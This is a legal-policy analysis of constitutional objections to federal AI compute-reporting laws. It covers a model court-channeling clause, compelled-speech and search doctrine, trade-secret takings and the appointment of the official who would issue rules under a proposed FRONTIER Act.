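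The deadline in subsection (b) is firm. Otherwise, a judge might excuse a late filing that fell outside the listed exceptions, because the Supreme Court held in *Harrow v. Department of Defense* (2024) that a 60-day deadline for appeals was not automatically absolute.

> **Model channeling clause written for this reference**
>
> (a) COURT.—The United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit has exclusive jurisdiction over any proceeding, other than an enforcement proceeding, that challenges—
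>
> (1) this Act;
>
> (2) a regulation or order under this Act; or
>
> (3) the Secretary's failure to issue a regulation that this Act requires.
>
> This subsection applies to constitutional claims.
>
> (b) DEADLINE.—A person who challenges a regulation or order shall file a petition within 60 days after the Secretary publishes the regulation in the Federal Register or serves the order on that person. The court has no jurisdiction over a later petition except as subsection (c) provides.
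>
> (c) LATER PETITIONS.—A person may file a petition after that deadline—
>
> (1) within 60 days after the regulation first requires that person to report, if neither that person nor any affiliate could have filed a petition earlier; or
>
> (2) within 60 days after new grounds arise, if the petition rests only on those grounds.
>
> (d) ENFORCEMENT.—In a civil proceeding to enforce this Act, no court may consider the validity of a regulation or order, or whether the Secretary correctly interpreted this Act in issuing it, if the defendant had an adequate opportunity to raise the objection in a petition under this section. This subsection does not apply to a constitutional claim or to a criminal prosecution.
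>
> (e) SCHEDULE.—The court shall expedite each petition. Filing a petition does not suspend a regulation or order.
>
> (f) WRONG COURT.—If a person files a challenge covered by subsection (a) in another court, that court shall transfer it to the court named in subsection (a). The original filing date counts under subsections (b) and (c).

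## Constitutional claims that a clear delegation does not answer

An express delegation helps show that Congress authorized the Secretary of Commerce to make a rule. A developer can concede that and still argue that the rule compels speech, authorizes unlawful searches, takes property without compensation, or was issued by the wrong official. The speech, search and property claims are weak if the rule requires only a confidential count of computing operations, and they grow stronger as the required report expands to safety tests, predictions and internal documents. The strength of the claim about the wrong official depends on who issues the rule.

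### Two tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require such ads to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

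In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply that lenient test to a notice that California required licensed pregnancy clinics to post, including clinics opposed to abortion. The notice said that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. That requirement failed even the lenient test, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and the burden was heavy.

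If *Zauderer* does not apply, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to compelled commercial speech. The government must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to other compelled speech. Few laws survive that test, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

An operation count is a fact about the developer's own work, and stating it does not require taking a political position. But *Zauderer* was about advertising, and a confidential report on an unfinished model is not an advertisement. A developer could therefore argue that the report is not commercial speech and that the reporting requirement must survive strict scrutiny.

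### Reports that go to the government

Drugmakers made a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). When the price of a drug that costs at least $100 a month rises by 10 percent or more in a year, Oregon requires the manufacturer to report its revenue, costs and past prices, and to explain the increase. The state posts most of this information online. PhRMA, the drugmakers' trade association, argued that strict scrutiny applies to every required report that is not commercial speech, while Oregon argued that it applies only to reports that make a company express a political or ideological view.

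The court gave several reasons for preferring Oregon's approach, but it upheld the law because facts about the economics of drugs on the market are commercial speech and the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented over the requirement to explain price increases, but agreed that Oregon could demand prices, revenue and the length of time a drug had been on sale. This suggests that requiring plain figures is fairly safe.

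*Stolfi* does not fully answer the developer's argument, because a model still in training is not on the market. *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011) is a better precedent, and it comes from the D.C. Circuit, where the model channeling clause would send the case. An investment manager objected to filing quarterly lists of its holdings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The court considered only the filing with the SEC, not later publication, and upheld the requirement under a test close to the most lenient in constitutional law. A quarterly operation count is much the same kind of report.

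The D.C. Circuit has been stricter about public statements. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), it struck down a requirement that some companies state, in their filings and on their websites, that their products had not been found "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that might have financed war in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The majority thought this forced companies to condemn their own products.

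The Supreme Court may soon reconsider how to treat reports to the government. PhRMA (2026) has asked it to review the Oregon decision, and in June the justices asked for the federal government's views (Law360, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (Morgan, 2026), published by the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, says that only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions each term get such a request. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026), filed a brief arguing that compelled speech typically requires strict scrutiny. If the Court agreed and applied that test to compute reports, the government would have to prove that it needed each item. It could make a good case for the operation count, which is about the least it could ask for, but would have more trouble justifying a long questionnaire.

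### Counts and predictions

Keeping reports confidential does not always protect a reporting law from a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court thought they still forced companies to give opinions about lawful speech. A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that required large social media companies to submit reports, which the state published, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views on contested subjects.

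The court distinguished facts from opinions more precisely on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the split decision, which is preliminary and so decides only who is likely to win.

| Climate disclosure | Likely result | Closest compute equivalent |
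|---|---|---|
| A company's emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Valid | A developer's count of its own operations |
| Emissions by its suppliers, customers and others | Invalid | A cloud company's estimate of what its customers are training |
| Its climate-related financial risks | Invalid | A developer's published forecast of catastrophic risk |

The Ninth Circuit majority treated a company's own emissions as commercial speech because the figures were factual and useful to investors. It applied intermediate scrutiny and credited studies that found mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It considered other companies' emissions too far removed from the reporting company's own business. The climate risk reports required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and to make value judgments about how climate change should affect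 their strategy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

A cloud company has a weaker First Amendment claim if it only has to report facts it already knows. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a lawyer's First Amendment objection to a tax form for reporting who made large cash payments. He only had to pass on information his clients had given him voluntarily. A compute rule can likewise require a cloud company to report who rented a cluster and for how long, but it should not make the company investigate or guess what the customer did with it.

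#### The FRONTIER Act's risk assessments

The July version of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments on its website. A developer would compare these disclosures to the climate-risk reports. The government could answer that the law does not dictate a viewpoint, because the assessments concern the developer's own product and follow its own safety framework.

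Courts would probably treat the facts in such an assessment differently from the opinions. If a developer had to report that its model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about making dangerous pathogens, it would be reporting a fact, even if people disagree about what the score means. A statement that the model's risk to society is acceptable is an opinion, and a law that made the developer publish one would be much more vulnerable. Congress should ask which tests a developer ran and what the scores were, and leave any conclusion to the developer or the government. The bill's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use go to the Under Secretary confidentially. The confidentiality helps, but the summaries still contain predictions, as the confidential reports in *NetChoice* did.

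*Sanchez* also shows why the purpose of a reporting requirement needs supporting evidence. California said its emissions law would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court rejected this justification because the record did not show that companies routinely made such claims. Part of the law survived because two other justifications had better support. The whole law could still be struck down, since the trial judge must now decide whether the valid part can operate without the invalid one. The severability provisions in the model review-and-remedy clause are meant to prevent a similar result.

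#### xAI's challenge to California

A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post summaries of their training data. xAI sued, claiming the law violates its speech, property and due process rights. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He criticized the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but an injunction at that stage required it to show that success was likely.

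xAI has appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed in July. It urges the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. If xAI wins, developers will cite the ruling against every AI disclosure law, but a compute count would still be easier to defend. The California law makes a company describe its data to the public, including its competitors, whereas a compute report can give one number to an official who keeps it secret.

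#### Reports as a condition of training

A reporting duty raises a different speech problem if companies must satisfy it before building a model. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI but not a model's weights. They think courts may treat a government approval system as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, but they expect a carefully designed system to survive.

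The July bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration statement. This is far from full licensing, because the Under Secretary has no stated power to reject a complete statement. But a compute law can avoid even the risk of being treated as a licensing scheme by punishing a missing report with a fine and letting the training continue.

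### Demands for records and inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, including searches of business records, but it is a weak defense against a scheduled reporting requirement. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require reports from companies because the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite, and the information was reasonably relevant. In 1974, the Court rejected banks' Fourth Amendment objections to reporting large cash transactions. A rule that requires the same report of operation counts from every developer should pass easily.

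The Secretary has a harder case if she doubts a count and wants to see the training logs. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a city ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the inspection provision by five votes to four because an owner could not have a neutral person review the demand before facing punishment. It did not question the duty to keep the records. The Court explained that the police could issue a subpoena without a judge's approval and that an administrative officer could consider the hotel's objections.

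The government can skip this kind of review in a few "closely regulated" industries. The majority in *Patel* said the Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Government lawyers could argue that frontier AI is at least as dangerous as some of these, but the AI industry has no comparable history of federal inspection, so a drafter should not count on the exception.

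A law that authorizes data center inspections should also account for the warrant requirement. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one without suspecting a violation if they chose the site under a neutral plan. The Secretary could use such a plan to choose a few large clusters to inspect each year.

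The July FRONTIER Act may raise the same problem, because it penalizes developers for each day they refuse a private verifier's demand for access. The verifier is not a government body, but in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads conducted under federal rules. If a neutral officer took two weeks to uphold a demand that a developer had refused, the developer could already owe $14 million at the bill's maximum rate.

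The bill is less vulnerable to challenge where the government itself asks for documents. The developer must show the Under Secretary an unredacted verification report and its supporting materials on request, but breaching that duty is not on the list of violations that carry penalties. To enforce it, the Attorney General would have to ask a court for an injunction, and the developer could raise its objections there before it owed any penalty.

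The model clauses in the earlier sections do not authorize inspections. If Congress wants to add that power, it should require companies to keep the records supporting each count for a fixed period and let the Secretary obtain them by subpoena. A developer that promptly challenged a subpoena would owe no penalties until a judge or independent officer ruled, but it would have to preserve the records while it waited. These protections matter little if the law only collects counts, but they are essential if officials can demand internal messages, model weights or access to a running system.

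### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. An operation count may be a trade secret, because a rival could use it to estimate a model's cost or how efficiently it was trained. But the owner loses little if the government keeps the count confidential. A takings claim is therefore weak against confidential reports of any length and much stronger once the government publishes details or uses them to help a competitor.

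The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned health and safety data that pesticide makers gave the EPA. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law had led the company to expect. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed protection for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so the EPA could owe compensation if it published those data or used them to evaluate a rival's product. There was no taking of data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because Monsanto knew in advance how the agency could use and disclose them.

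A promise of confidentiality makes developers more willing to report, but it is expensive to withdraw. Congress should state the exceptions at the start, including disclosure to a court, to Congress and to agencies responding to a threat, so that developers cannot reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

But advance notice may not be enough to justify publication. Monsanto received a license to sell pesticides in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a similar government benefit. A developer that needs no license to train a model could argue that it gets nothing in exchange for its secrets. It could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state ingredient lists it could publish.

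In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to Oregon's power to publish drugmakers' trade secrets when the public interest required it. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, according to PhRMA, and the state had never published one. According to PhRMA's petition, the court reasoned that companies in a "highly regulated" industry cannot expect secrecy. PhRMA is asking the Supreme Court to reject that rule. Even if the rule survives, it will be less useful against AI developers, whose industry has had little federal regulation.

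A developer that proves a taking by the federal government can normally recover money but cannot stop the program. But several developers' training methods could be worth billions of dollars, so losing such a case could cost the government a lot.

#### Confidentiality and use limits

The model procedure clause exempts reports from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but it does not stop the Secretary from publishing them. Congress could add: "The Secretary may use a report only to carry out this Act or to protect national security or public safety, and may not publish information that identifies a developer's computing power." The limit on use would keep the department from using one company's report to help another or to bargain over the price of a government contract. It would also help defend the law against the speech claim by making it easier to show that the law goes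 no further than necessary.

The July FRONTIER Act allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish, and it requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports and risk summaries to staff who need them. State attorneys general who opt in also receive these reports, but the bill does not impose the same limit on their offices or exempt their copies from state public-records laws. A compute statute should require any state official who receives a report to follow the federal limits.

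The bill also lets the Under Secretary decide whether a developer has redacted too much from a verification report. It does not specify what happens next, but a developer that kept the redaction could face daily penalties. Congress should give developers time to seek relief in court before they must publish the redacted material.

### The official who makes the rules

The Constitution requires the President to appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers. The July FRONTIER Act gives most rulemaking power to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints without a Senate vote. This appointment is lawful only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer, which depends mainly on whether Senate-confirmed officials direct and supervise her work.

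*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges, whom the Secretary of Commerce also appoints. They could cancel a patent without review by any superior in the executive branch. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that inferior officers could not have that much unreviewable power. It therefore let the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent Office review their decisions.

The Court reached a different result in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). A task force of volunteer experts recommends preventive health services, and insurers must cover the ones it rates highly. The Court held 6–3 that the task force's members were inferior officers because the Secretary of Health and Human Services could remove them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect.

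The July bill clearly meets half of that test, because it does not protect the Under Secretary from removal, and the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove her. But the bill does not state whether the Secretary can reverse one of her rules, and firing her would not cancel a rule she had already published. The bill expressly gives the Secretary final authority over emergency orders, so a challenger could argue that Congress meant the Under Secretary to have final authority over everything else.

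The government would still probably win. The law in *Braidwood* called the task force "independent", but the Court still found that the Secretary could supervise it. A judge would likely read the July bill's silence the same way to avoid a constitutional problem. However, the government in *Braidwood* could also point to older laws that put the health service under the Secretary's direction, and the bill has no similar sentence.

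Congress can remove the doubt by giving the power to the Secretary, as the model clauses do, and letting her assign the work to an Under Secretary. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to issue rules in her own name, it could require Senate confirmation for that office or add that "the Secretary may review, change or reverse any decision of the Under Secretary before or after it takes effect". The Secretary would still have to follow the rulemaking procedures to change a final rule.

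The content of the required reports affects the consequences of this claim, but not its strength. If a court cancelled the Under Secretary's rules, developers would still have to file an operation count required by the statute itself, but they could stop filing any safety-test results that only her rules required.
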